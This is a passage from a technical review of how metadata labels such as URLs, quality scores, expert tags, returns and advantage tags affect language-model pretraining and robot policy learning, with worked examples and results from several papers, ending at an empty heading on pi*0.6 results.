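These differences are small, and the baseline is probably a single run, since its scores are identical in the two papers, while the scores that beat it are averages of three runs. The results for addresses agree only partly with the earlier work. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* could not reproduce the MeCo result. Its run with a cooldown scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training, and it points to differences in data, models and evaluation software. In the MeCo experiments, using the full address scored barely higher than using the domain name alone (56.8 against 56.7), while *Beyond URLs* found a larger gap (47.7 against 47.2).

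URLs make next-token prediction easier partly because the model can copy words from them. The end of en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata, for example, contains a word that also appears in the page. Training loss therefore fell faster with URLs than with any other label, and it was a poor predictor of scores on the nine tasks.

Adding a second label to a useful one didn't help. A model given both the address and the rounded quality score averaged 46.1, lower than a model with ordinary training. A model given the address and the finer quality score learned faster early on but finished no better than a model without labels.

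Labels can also go at the end of the document. The model must then predict the label from the text, which may push it to keep track of what kind of text it has read. Free-worded topics placed at the end raised the average to 47.3, and the rounded quality score, which had no effect at the front, raised it to 47.1. A model trained this way learns p(label | text) instead of p(text | label). It may learn faster, but users can't steer its output by setting a label before generation.

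### Choosing an author

*Beyond URLs* left the label empty when it tested its models, so its results show that the finer quality scores helped the models learn faster. Whether asking for a high score produces better text needs a separate test.

The MeCo experiments did test steering, by putting a web address in front of each question. In one test, the researchers wrote a plausible address for each task, such as factquizmaster.com, without trying alternatives. These addresses raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and the ordinary model's from 55.7 to 55.8. The questions in that test followed five solved examples, which already show the model what kind of page it should write. The address mattered more without the examples. On commonsense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 53.6 with the address of the forum 4chan, and 60.9 with a trivia site's address.

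Starting samples with en.wikipedia.org also reduced toxicity. On Korbak and colleagues' test, which the researchers ran on unprompted samples from each model, the address cut the toxicity of the model trained with address labels several-fold compared with ordinary sampling. It reduced toxicity less in the ordinary model, which had trained without the labels. The model had learned what Wikipedia pages are like from about one training document in 400.

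These results came after the cooldown, so 16 billion tokens of unlabeled text did not erase the effect of the label. They are weaker evidence that the effect would survive fine-tuning on a new task, as with a robot policy, because the cooldown used more of the same kind of text.

The random-string result doesn't carry over to steering, where users can invent addresses. A user can guess how a model will interpret factquizmaster.com because its words have meaning. A model trained on random strings would presumably learn just as quickly, but the user would need a list of which string stood for which site and could not make up a new one.

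*URLs Help, Topics Guide* tested three kinds of label for steering. Supplying a suitable label raised the average score from 47.8 to 48.3 for the model trained with URLs and from 46.7 to 47.5 for the one trained with topics and formats. Adding "Quality Score: 5" raised the quality-score model from 46.6 to 47.0, barely above the 46.7 from ordinary training. Cui and colleagues got much larger gains from quality labels on mathematics and code. One likely reason is that the worst text had already been filtered out of FineWeb-Edu, so the model had little contrast in quality to learn from.

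The researchers then strengthened the label with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation. At each step, the model computes its scores for the next token twice, once with the label and once with an empty one, and the difference is multiplied by a factor γ:

s = s_empty + γ · (s_label − s_empty)

With γ = 0 the label has no effect, and γ = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. A larger γ strengthens the label's effect beyond what appears in the training data with that label. Suppose there are two possible next words, and with γ = 1 the label raises the probability of one from 20% to 40%. That probability becomes 52% with γ = 1.5 and 93% with γ = 4.

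OpenAI's language model GPT-4o graded short continuations of health and history prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness and relevance. The table compares output without a label to output with the label and γ = 1.5, both for models trained with that label and for an ordinary model.

| Prompts | Label | Trained with label | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Medical news address | 8.19 → 8.70 | 7.98 → 8.12 |
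| Health | Topic and format | 8.01 → 9.07 | 7.75 → 7.66 |
| Health | Quality Score: 5 | 8.20 → 8.69 | 8.37 → 8.09 |
| History | Encyclopedia address | 5.70 → 6.73 | 4.88 → 6.45 |
| History | Topic and format | 5.35 → 7.15 | 5.19 → 6.04 |
| History | Quality Score: 5 | 5.36 → 6.45 | 5.52 → 7.04 |

The topic and format labels were best for steering the model, even though they had not sped up learning. The evidence for steering with the quality label was the weakest. On history prompts, the ordinary model improved more from "Quality Score: 5" than the model trained with quality scores, so the gain on those prompts may come from amplifying a plain prompt. The ordinary model had already read plenty of text in which a good mark is followed by good work.

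Strong guidance can also make the model match a label at the expense of accuracy. Given the label for a personal fashion blog and asked to complete a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated, the model answered at γ = 4 that he wore too much jewelry.

### Why labels can hurt with short prompts

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training with URLs sped up learning only on tests that put five solved examples before the question. With those examples, the model scored 47.8, against 46.7 for ordinary training. Without them, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, had already found an extreme version of this pattern in artificial data, where they knew the true source of every string.

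Their sources were grammars. Each grammar starts from one symbol and replaces it with two or three others, then replaces each of those, for five rounds. Each round has two possible sets of replacement rules, which makes 2⁵ = 32 grammars. Their smaller example, a grammar with two rounds, can produce only the strings 0001, 00101, 11101 and 111101. After seeing 111, a model that knows this grammar is in use can narrow the rest down to 01 or 101, while a model that doesn't know must also consider everything the other grammars allow.

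The label told the model which rules applied in the first one, three or all five rounds. Half of the training strings carried it, and the other half had blanks in its place. At test time, the model always got blanks and had to complete a string from its opening. A completion counted as correct if the combined rules of all the grammars could produce the whole string.

| Rounds the label described | 5 opening symbols | 10 | 25 | 50 |
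|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Labels hurt much more with short openings than they helped with long ones. With openings of five symbols, the full label lowered the model's score from 81% to zero. With 25 or 50 symbols, partial labels raised the score by two to seven points, and the full label made no real difference.

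Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the model's prediction in two. Let x be the text so far, y what comes next, and j the hidden source. Then

p(y | x) = Σ_j p(y | x, j) · p(j | x)

When the source label is missing at test time, the model has to infer the source from the text, p(j | x), and predict how text from each source continues, p(y | x, j). Training with labels teaches the second task well but the first poorly, because the label already supplies j.

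An invented example shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose half of a corpus comes from a forum about dogs and half from a guide to trees. After "the bark was", the next word is "loud" 90% of the time on the dog forum and 10% of the time in the tree guide, and otherwise it is "rough". The text before the phrase contains clue words, each four times as common on the dog forum as in the tree guide. One clue makes the dog forum 80% likely, so the right probability for "loud" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

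Two imperfect models can make different errors. One, trained without labels, infers the source perfectly but slightly blurs the difference between the sites, estimating that they use "loud" 80% and 20% of the time. The other, trained with labels, has learned exactly how often each site uses "loud", but it underuses the clues to the source, treating each as only twice as common on the dog forum.

| Probability of "loud" | One clue | Four clues |
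|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 74% | 90% |
| Trained without labels | 68% | 80% |
| Trained with labels | 63% | 85% |

The model trained without labels is closer to the correct answer after one clue, but the model trained with labels is closer after four, because by then even a model that uses clues poorly can identify the source with fair confidence. If the user supplies the label, the model trained with labels gives 90% immediately.

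Higuchi and colleagues also found direct evidence for the weaker inference by training linear classifiers to read the grammar from each model's internal activity. After very short openings, the classifiers did about as well as chance on the models with three or five rounds of labels, and clearly better on the model without labels. By 50 to 100 symbols, most of the gap had closed.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with this account. When tested without labels, the models had almost the same next-token loss whatever labels they had trained with, even at particular positions near the start of a string. If a model predicted badly after five symbols, its loss there should be higher, and models with equal loss should normally produce about equally grammatical strings. The way the researchers generated the completions may therefore have contributed to the drop to zero.

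Performance also appears to drop far less on real text. The web-address model lost nothing on short prompts. The model trained on rounded quality scores scored about a point lower on the question alone (45.8 against 46.7), but the gap shrank to at most 0.1 when five examples came first. Higuchi and colleagues mixed labeled and blank strings throughout training and didn't try a cooldown, a final stretch of training in which the model always has to infer the source. Leaving the label off half the strings evidently didn't give their models enough practice, so tag dropout alone may not prevent the problem.

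### Whether models learn to trust a source

Labels may speed up learning by teaching a model to favor useful sources, much as people are more inclined to believe a claim from an encyclopedia than one from an anonymous forum. In support of this hypothesis, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* cites an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) in which a special token in front of made-up biographies helped a model memorize them when the rest of its training data was unrelated text.

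Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested the idea more directly. They took facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced each name with a random alias, and fine-tuned a language model of 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Definitions stated who an alias referred to, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the person, for example that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings, used as tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

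In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, and no questions. All of these definitions were correct. When they then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, although the questions contained no tags and nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

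The tag changed what the model kept from a document during training, and the user had no label to set afterwards, so the effect is neither faster learning in the usual sense nor steering. A model can learn that a meaningless string marks text worth absorbing if the string has previously appeared with useful text. The random strings in the MeCo experiments could therefore have done more than group documents, and the experiment that used them in place of addresses doesn't rule out that models learn to favor good sites.

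However, "reliable" here means only that text with a given tag agreed with the rest of the training data. If most of that data repeated a mistake, a source that shared the mistake would look reliable. When the researchers made the tags imperfect, so that one usually marked true definitions and the other usually marked false ones, the model sometimes absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more than true ones with the distrusted tag, even though answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions.

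The results also did not entirely fit the idea that the model trusts reliable tags more. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag, which they could not explain. When they trained on both stages' data together, the model again did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

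## Theory: what a label selects when the model acts

A tag changes which action an agent takes, and the action changes the situation the agent faces next. Bayes' rule gives the effect on a single action exactly. The tag's effect on later situations also depends on the environment, and this dependence causes most of the difficulties with labeling demonstrators.

### How a label reweights actions

Let o be what the agent observes, a an action it could take, and I the event that a clip carries the label the user will ask for, such as "expert". In the training data, p(a | o) is the share of people who took action a after observing o. Of those people's clips, a share p(I | o, a) carries the label. Among all clips with observation o, the share is p(I | o). Then

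p(a | o, I) = p(a | o) · p(I | o, a) / p(I | o)

The denominator, p(I | o), is the same for every action, so p(a | o, I) is proportional to p(a | o) · p(I | o, a). Conditioning weights each action's ordinary probability by how often that action came with the label. In the earlier example, where experts made 20% of the clips, action A appeared in 42% of all clips, and experts made 43% of the clips that showed it. The multiplier is 0.43 / 0.2, or about 2.14, which raises A's probability from 42% to 90%.

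An action that nobody took keeps a probability of zero. A rare action also stays fairly rare, because p(I | o, a) can't exceed 1, which limits the multiplier to 1 / p(I | o). If a fifth of the clips with observation o carry the label, conditioning can make an action at most five times as likely. An action that one person in a thousand takes will then come up at most once in 200 tries on average.

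Strictly, o must include the recent history as well as the current frame. Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this is necessary when the data come from a mixture of policies, as they do when many people made the clips.

### Amplifying the label

Classifier-free guidance, which the web-address experiments used to strengthen a label on text, has a counterpart for actions:

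π(a | o) ∝ p(a | o) · ( p(a | o, I) / p(a | o) )^β

Here π is the guided policy, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is a strength that the user sets after training, like γ in the text experiments. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(I | o, a), so π is also proportional to p(a | o) · p(I | o, a)^β.

The model has to predict actions both with and without the label, so developers use tag dropout. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) leaves the label off a random 10% of training examples. Its policies start from random numbers and refine them into an action over several steps. At each step, the refinement is (1 − β) times the unlabeled prediction plus β times the labeled one, the same arithmetic that the text experiments applied to word scores. *ACG* (2025), on robot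 policies, instead starts from the labeled distribution and uses an exponent λ = β − 1, so λ = 2 corresponds to β = 3.

A large β pushes actions to extremes. Suppose drivers in a set of clips take a bend at one of four speeds, and the expert tag is more common at higher speeds.

| Speed | Share of all clips | Share of those clips tagged "expert" | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 3 | Policy at β = 5 |
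|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 30% | 10% | 14% | 1% | under 1% |
| 50 km/h | 50% | 20% | 46% | 15% | 2% |
| 60 km/h | 18% | 40% | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| 70 km/h | 2% | 80% | 7% | 39% | 77% |

Ordinary conditioning raises speeds slightly. At β = 5, the policy mostly picks a speed that only 2% of drivers chose, because the exponent magnifies differences in the tag rate but not in the share of clips. With a large enough β, the action with the highest tag rate becomes the most likely choice, however rare it is. The policy then depends most on the estimate with the least data, since the 80% tag rate comes from only 2% of the clips.

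Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) warn of this effect in *π*0.6*, a report on a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence. High guidance can drive actions to the extremes of the range in the data, which leads to aggressive behavior. They found it easier to be stricter about which actions get the tag and to use little or no guidance.

The formula also applies to one action at a time. *PrefPI* (2026) writes it for whole trajectories (full sequences of situations and actions) but calls this an idealization, because in practice the guidance acts only inside the policy that generates the actions. A trajectory also includes the world's responses, which the agent does not control at any value of β.

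### When reweighting improves the policy

Reweighting helps if the label favors better actions. Frans and colleagues make this precise using each action's advantage A, which is how much better or worse the action is than the reference policy's average action in the same situation. Here the reference policy is the unlabeled behavior p(a | o). They prove that if each action is weighted by a function f(A) that is bounded, never negative, and never falls as A rises, the reweighted policy earns at least as much on average as the reference policy.

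The average advantage under the reference policy is zero by definition. Weights that rise with advantage move probability from worse actions to better ones, so the new policy's average advantage is zero or more in every situation. By a standard theorem in reinforcement learning, the new policy therefore does at least as well as the reference policy over a whole episode.

If f never decreases as A increases, neither does f^β, so the guarantee holds for every β ≥ 0, however strong the guidance. But the proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and a trained network has neither. In simulated tasks where each example was labeled with the goal that the agent later reached, raising β from 1 to 3 increased success from 4% to 30% in the largest point-robot maze and from 13% to 37% in a cube-moving task with camera input. In another maze, which had teleporters, success went from 46% to 41%,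 a difference within the noise. Performance generally rose with β but sometimes fell past a certain point, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data.

Frans and colleagues found that changing β could improve performance even with the simplest advantage tag, which marks an action "good" if its advantage is zero or more. In theory, β should make no difference here, because the tag's weight f is either 0 or 1, and both numbers stay the same when raised to any positive power. The gain must come from the way the network approximates the two distributions, and the theorem can't be used to predict when it will appear.

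An expert tag differs from an advantage tag because its weight, p(I | o, a), is the probability that someone who took action a after observing o is an expert. This weight meets the theorem's condition only if experts are more common among people who took better actions. In the table above, the tag rate rises with speed, so if 70 km/h is the worst speed for that bend, the guarantee doesn't apply and more guidance makes the policy worse.

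### Labels of the output, the author and the outcome

The meaning of p(I | o, a) depends on what the label describes. For example, the words of a completed text determine its toxicity score, so a model that sampled perfectly from the "good" distribution would produce only text that scores as good.

A chess rating describes the *author* of a move, so the multiplier is large for any move that strong players make and weak players don't. A habit unrelated to winning gets the same boost as a good move if it is equally typical of strong players.

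A win label describes the outcome, which depends on the action, everything the player did afterwards, and chance. Conditioning on a win selects actions that were followed by good luck as well as actions that caused good results.

Suppose people choose between a safe action that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Half the data show each choice. The gamble pays 0.8 on average, so the average payoff in the data is 0.9. If we label every clip with its payoff and condition the policy on the highest label, 2, the policy always gambles, because the safe action never pays 2 and so p(I | safe) = 0. It earns 0.8 on average, less than a policy that copies everyone. More data would not help, because the model has correctly learned that everyone who received 2 in the data had gambled.

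A rating averaged over many episodes mostly avoids this. Suppose half the people always play safe, the other half always gamble, and each person's label depends on their average payoff.

| Label the user asks for | Chance of the safe action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.90 |
| This clip paid 2 | 0% | 0.80 |
| This clip paid at least 1 | 71% | 0.94 |
| This person averaged at least 1 over 100 episodes | 97% | 0.99 |

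In a single episode, 40% of gamblers get a payoff of at least 1, but fewer than 3% average at least 1 over 100 episodes. The user still has to request the right average. A safe player always averages exactly 1, so any player who averages more is a lucky gambler, and requesting the highest average would again select for luck.

### Policies conditioned on returns

Researchers have studied outcome labels most closely in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The usual label is the *return*, the total reward in an episode. Work on conditioning on returns goes back to at least 2019, but Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) popularized the approach with *Decision Transformer*. They trained a transformer on sequences of returns, states and actions, where the return given before each action was the reward still to come in that episode. To use the model,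 they set a target return, ran the action it predicted, subtracted the reward received from the target, and repeated.

This worked well on standard benchmarks. On a scale where 100 is expert level, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over nine datasets of simulated walking robots, compared with 63.9 for CQL, a strong conventional method, and 46.4 for plain cloning. On several tasks, the achieved return closely followed the requested one. Cloning only the top 10% of the robot data did about as well as conditioning on all of it. Conditioning had its clearest advantage where data were scarce, because the model still learned from the weaker episodes. On the Atari game Breakout, with only 1% of the available recordings, conditioning scored 267.5, plain cloning 138.9, and cloning the top 10% 28.5.

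The model also needed history, and its Breakout score fell to 73.9 when its input contained only the latest step. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier steps help it identify which policy produced the actions, much as earlier moves help identify a chess player's strength.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later method that replaced the transformer with a small ordinary network and matched it on most tasks, so most of the performance seems to have come from the return label. The survey also describes a general weakness of this approach. When outcomes are random, conditioning on a high return selects actions with a good best case (a high upper tail) rather than a high average.

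Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the problem with a gambling task in which one of three actions always pays 1 and the other two lose money on average. Asking for a return of exactly 1, the highest average return available, doesn't solve the problem, because a third of the episodes that paid 1 came from a gamble worth −2.5 on average. A policy that copies those episodes earns −0.17 on average. The Decision Transformer's best result after training was −0.02.

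They also prove that a conditioned policy can reliably produce the outcome given as its label only if the label carries no information about how the world will respond beyond what the earlier states and actions already give. A toxicity score meets this condition because the world's response to a word is just the text with that word added. A payoff does not, because knowing that the gamble paid 2 means knowing how the dice fell.

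A rating earned in other games should pass, except that strong chess players tend to meet strong opponents, so a player's rating also gives information about the opponent's replies. The chess model described earlier avoids this leak because it received both players' ratings.

The remedy from Paster and colleagues, called ESPER, resembles the averaged rating. One network sorts episodes into clusters that help predict the agent's actions but don't help a second network predict the world's responses. Each episode then gets its cluster's average return as a label. The best scores, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, were:

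| Task | Conditioned on the episode's return | Conditioned on the cluster's average | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

**Coverage.** Luck isn't the only obstacle. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of the return that the user asks for:

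shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

H is the number of steps in an episode, with a reward of up to 1 per step. ε is the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result, and α is the share of recorded episodes that reached the requested return. If the world is fully predictable, ε is zero and the policy achieves the requested return, provided that some recorded episodes did. With ε = 0.001, H = 10 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With the same ε and H but α = 0.01, the bound exceeds 10 and guarantees nothing.

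Even in a predictable world, the returns that identify the good choice may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task of H steps in which a good first choice leads to a place where a reward of 1 is available at each step, but the people in the data collect it only 10% of the time. A worse first choice leads to a reward of 0.5, which they collect half the time. Most episodes with a moderate total began with the worse choice. Only totals above H/2 identify the good choice, and they occur less than once in 10^(H/2) episodes. For a 20-step task, that is less than once in ten billion.

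Methods that estimate the value of each step separately can combine the good opening of one episode with the good ending of another, which researchers call stitching. Return conditioning cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data, because its label covers the whole episode. An "expert" tag on a whole clip has the same limitation.

**Requests above the data.** Users will want to ask for better results than anyone in the data achieved. Chen and colleagues found that this sometimes worked. In the Atari game Seaquest, targets above the best recorded return produced higher scores. But *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found across its tests that achieved return followed the target up to about the best return in the dataset and dropped sharply beyond it. How sharply it dropped depended on the quality of the data and the design of the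 network.

**Success as the label.** Russo's paper, the main theoretical reply to these criticisms since 2025, argues that conditioning on outcomes goes wrong when the label doesn't match the aim. If the aim is to succeed and the label marks success, exact conditioning can't lower the success rate. Its typical failure is to change almost nothing. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and people choose each equally often. Conditioning on success raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

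Payoffs can also be converted into faithful success labels. If each episode in the gambling example above is marked a success with probability equal to half its payoff, the safe action succeeds 50% of the time and the gamble 40%. Conditioning on success then chooses the safe action 56% of the time and raises the average payoff from 0.9 in the data to 0.911. Russo proves that the relative improvement on a single choice equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. Here that is (0.05 / 0.45)², or 1.2%, which matches the increase above. Because the label now favors the better action, guidance increases the improvement, and β = 10 raises the probability of the safe action to 90%.

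When a label only approximates the aim, the improvement is the faithful label's improvement multiplied by how much more sharply the approximate label separates the actions and by how well its ranking of them correlates with the true one. In the gambling example, the label "paid 2" separates the actions nine times as sharply as the faithful label, but the correlation is −1. The faithful label's gain of 0.011 therefore becomes a loss of 0.1, from 0.9 to 0.8.

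A somewhat demanding label can therefore work better than a faithful one. In a simulated choice among 100 options, one reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 and varied widely. Moderately high thresholds led to the good option much faster than faithful labels did, but very high thresholds led to the volatile options instead.

The same theory gives a way to check, without running the agent, whether a label helps. With a faithful label, the improvement equals the amount by which conditioning changes the policy, so if the labeled and unlabeled predictions hardly differ, the label can't be helping much. However, Russo's results apply to exact conditioning and mostly leave out the errors that come from finite data.

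### Drift and missing recoveries

A cloned policy makes small errors, and each error leads to a situation slightly different from those in the training data, where further errors are more likely. Suppose the policy errs with probability at most ε per step while it stays on familiar ground. In the worst case, it never recovers and loses every step from its first error to the end of an episode of H steps. An error at the first step costs H steps, one at the second costs H − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most

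ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε · H(H + 1)/2

In the standard worst-case argument about behavioral cloning, the policy never recovers from an error, so the expected loss grows with the square of the horizon H. With one error per 10,000 steps, the policy loses about 50 steps on average in an episode of 1,000 and about 200 in an episode of 2,000. If it recovered within 20 steps, it would lose only about 2 and 4. Data that show how to recover therefore matter more as tasks get longer.

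Labels add further sources of error. For return-conditioned policies trained on finite data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the loss is at most (C/α) · H² · √(2L). L is the average prediction error in training, and α is now the smallest chance of the requested return in any situation. C is the largest ratio between how often the conditioned policy reaches a situation and how often people in the data did. If the policy reaches a situation that nobody in the data did, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the loss.

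An untagged behavior prior can also drift because it infers who is acting from its own recent actions. In the earlier example, a single choice other than A lowers the chance of A at the next step from 42% to 32%. An expert tag keeps that chance at 90%, at least in an exact mixture.

The expert tag helps less in situations that experts rarely enter. Suppose 2,000 experts and 8,000 novices each record one clip of carrying a tray of cups. Experts tip a cup over in one clip in 1,000, and novices in one clip in ten. The data contain about two expert clips with a spilled cup and 800 novice ones. If no expert ever spilled one, p(I | o) is zero and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The network will still output an action for "expert, spilled cup", but it has to extrapolate. It might carry on as experts do with an upright cup, or do what novices do after a spill.

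Tagging errors make this problem worse. If the tagger mislabels one clip in ten, about 82 of the spilled-cup clips carry the expert tag, and novices made 80 of them. The tag identifies experts in ordinary situations, but on a spilled-cup clip it almost always marks a mislabeled novice. Novices also provide the demonstrations of cleaning up. Filtering would discard nearly all of these recoveries, while conditioning keeps them in training but under a tag that users don't request.

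An advantage tag avoids part of this problem because it compares actions within the same situation. The average advantage in each situation is zero, so at least one recorded action must be average or better. The tag can therefore mark the best recorded recovery regardless of who performed it, but only if the data includes someone in that situation.

The other remedy is to collect recoveries on purpose. Amin and colleagues let their robots work on their own while an expert watches and takes over when something goes wrong. This produces examples of what to do from the states the policy reaches. They always give these corrections the positive tag, whatever advantage their value model estimates, because they assume experts correct well. They also caution that taking over is disruptive and doesn't teach subtler things such as overall speed. Internet video can't provide such corrections because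 its demonstrators were recorded before the agent began to act.

### How text differs

A language model also takes its own output as input. In text, the equivalent of the spilled cup is a list of email addresses, a context in which Korbak and colleagues' model had almost never seen the "good" token. But some differences make drift milder in text.

Adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text, so successful examples contain no lucky responses from the world. Russo shows that a trained model's success rate differs from that of exact conditioning by at most √(M · Δ/2), where Δ is the model's total excess prediction loss over an episode and M is the largest ratio between how often successful demonstrations visited a situation and how often the exactly conditioned policy does. When actions have fixed consequences, M is 1, so luck does not loosen the bound. Long texts still accumulate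 error, because Δ adds up over every token. M would also be 1 in a predictable video game, but recordings of people in the physical world involve plenty of chance.

Web text also contains many recoveries, in which people correct themselves, change the subject, or answer rude comments politely. Because Korbak and colleagues tagged individual sentences, their models could learn from "good" sentences that came after "bad" ones. Tagging whole video clips as expert provides far fewer such examples, and a competent person's clip may contain no mistake to recover from. Some physical mistakes, such as breaking a cup, also can't be undone, while a writer can always follow a bad sentence with a good one.

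### Information missing from the video

People act on things that the camera doesn't record, such as a glance in a mirror, a sound, the weight of an object, or their own plan. Let h stand for this hidden information. A policy that sees only o learns an average over it:

p(a | o, I) = Σ_h p(h | o, I) · p(a | o, h, I)

The average can be bad even if every person in the data acted well. Suppose drivers reach a junction where a forward-facing camera can't see the side road, which is clear 70% of the time. Experts look to the side, go if it is clear and wait if it isn't. Novices always creep forward slowly and never hit anything. A policy given the expert tag can't see the side road, so it goes 70% of the time whether or not a car is coming. In 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of its attempts, it pulls out in front of a car. Given the novice tag, it creeps and stays safe.

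An outcome label is even worse. The expert went in every clip labeled as a quick, safe crossing, so a policy conditioned on that label always goes, and pulls out in front of a car 30% of the time. Like the gamble, the label fails Paster and colleagues' test, because it contains information about the side road that the policy lacks.

Advantage tags don't solve the problem either. Going immediately never led to a collision in these clips, so a value model trained on them would rate it the best action. More clips from the same drivers would reinforce this error. Clips of people who went without looking would correct it, and so would the agent's own attempts, preferably in simulation.

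Robot researchers know about the gap and often set it aside. Amin and colleagues treat each observation as a complete description of the situation, which they note is a common simplification that isn't true in general. It is a larger assumption for video of people, where nobody chose the camera angle with an agent in mind. Sound and a longer history each recover some of h, for instance if a car was visible a few seconds earlier.

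A skill tag may widen the gap. Experts notice things that novices miss, and if those things are off camera, the actions in the clips with the highest skill label depend most on information the policy doesn't have.

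## Robot models trained at scale with quality and advantage tags

Physical Intelligence, a US start-up, has trained two large robot policies with tags that work much like preference tokens. Both are *vision-language-action models*, which are pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output robot actions. The company ran the experiments on both models itself.

Amin and colleagues presented π*0.6 in November 2025. It has a single yes/no tag, which a second network assigns by estimating how much each action helped. π0.7 followed in April 2026, with three tags that record how fast an episode was, how good it was, and whether the robot made a mistake.

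### From a value estimate to a yes/no tag

Amin and colleagues pretrained π*0.6 on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations with many kinds of robot. They also trained a *value function*, a network that predicts how many steps remain until the robot finishes the task, given its camera images and the instruction. They trained this network on recorded episodes labeled as successes or failures. Each step subtracts one point and a failed ending subtracts a large penalty, so the value is close to zero when success is near and very low when failure is likely. They rescaled the values by the length of each task's longest episode to make short and long tasks comparable.

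The advantage of an action comes from comparing two predictions 50 steps apart, which is one second on these robots:

A = (steps remaining, predicted now) − 50 − (steps remaining, predicted 50 steps later)

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 500 steps. If it predicts 440 after the next 50 steps, the robot has made 60 steps' worth of progress in 50, and the advantage is 10. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 520, the advantage is −70.

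The policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" along with the instruction when the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. It trains on all the data, good and bad, and after training users always prompt it with the positive tag. Amin and colleagues leave the tag off 30% of the training examples, compared with 1% in Korbak and colleagues' text experiments.

The tag applies to a short run of actions, and the policy receives the tag again each time it predicts new ones. The tag's influence should therefore fade less than that of a single "good" token at the start of a text.

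During pretraining, Amin and colleagues used an estimate that takes less compute because it needs only one prediction per example. It compares the predicted number of remaining steps with the number the episode actually took. They acknowledge that this estimate is noisier. It is also closer to an outcome label and equally affected by luck. The 50-step version is affected by luck over only one second, but it depends on the value function being right twice.

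### Where to put the threshold

Amin and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task, but they describe the pretraining threshold in two conflicting ways. In the main text, it is the 30th percentile of the value function's predictions for the task, which would leave about 70% of the predictions above it. In the appendix, they choose it so that about 30% of the demonstration data count as positive. The appendix is probably more accurate, because it fits the later stages of training, where about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts usually count as positive.

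For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share of actions tagged positive to about 10%. Good demonstrations of this task had produced policies that succeeded often but worked slowly, and a stricter tag favors the fastest actions. Conditioning on the positive tag can make an action at most 1 / p(I | o) times as likely, which is 2.5 times when 40% of the recorded actions are positive and ten times when only 10% are.

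When a strict threshold tags only 10% of actions as positive, most competent actions get a negative tag, so the tag separates excellent actions from ordinary ones and a negative tag no longer implies a mistake.

### Learning from practice

After pretraining, Amin and colleagues adapted the model to one task at a time. They started by fine-tuning it on demonstrations of that task, all with the positive tag, which worked slightly better than letting the value function decide. They then repeated three steps:

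1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Some attempts include expert corrections.
2. The researchers retrain the value function on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. They compute new tags with it and retrain the policy on all the data.

In each round, they retrained both networks from the pretrained versions rather than the previous round's, to keep errors from building up. One round was often enough for a large improvement.

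The meaning of a "positive" tag changes from round to round. The value function predicts how the task would go under the mixture of human operators and earlier policies in the data. As the robot's attempts improve, the average performance in the data rises, so an action that was better than average in the first round may be worse than average in the second.

Human corrections always get the positive tag. The rest of the episode, in which the robot acted alone, stays in the data and is tagged using the value function. The positive tag can therefore mean either that an action had high advantage or that an expert was at the controls. Tagging every correction as positive keeps slow but sound rescues, which might not make the top 40%, from being tagged negative. But a clumsy correction gets the same tag as a good one, and Amin and colleagues concede that even experts don't correct consistently.

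### Results for π*0.6

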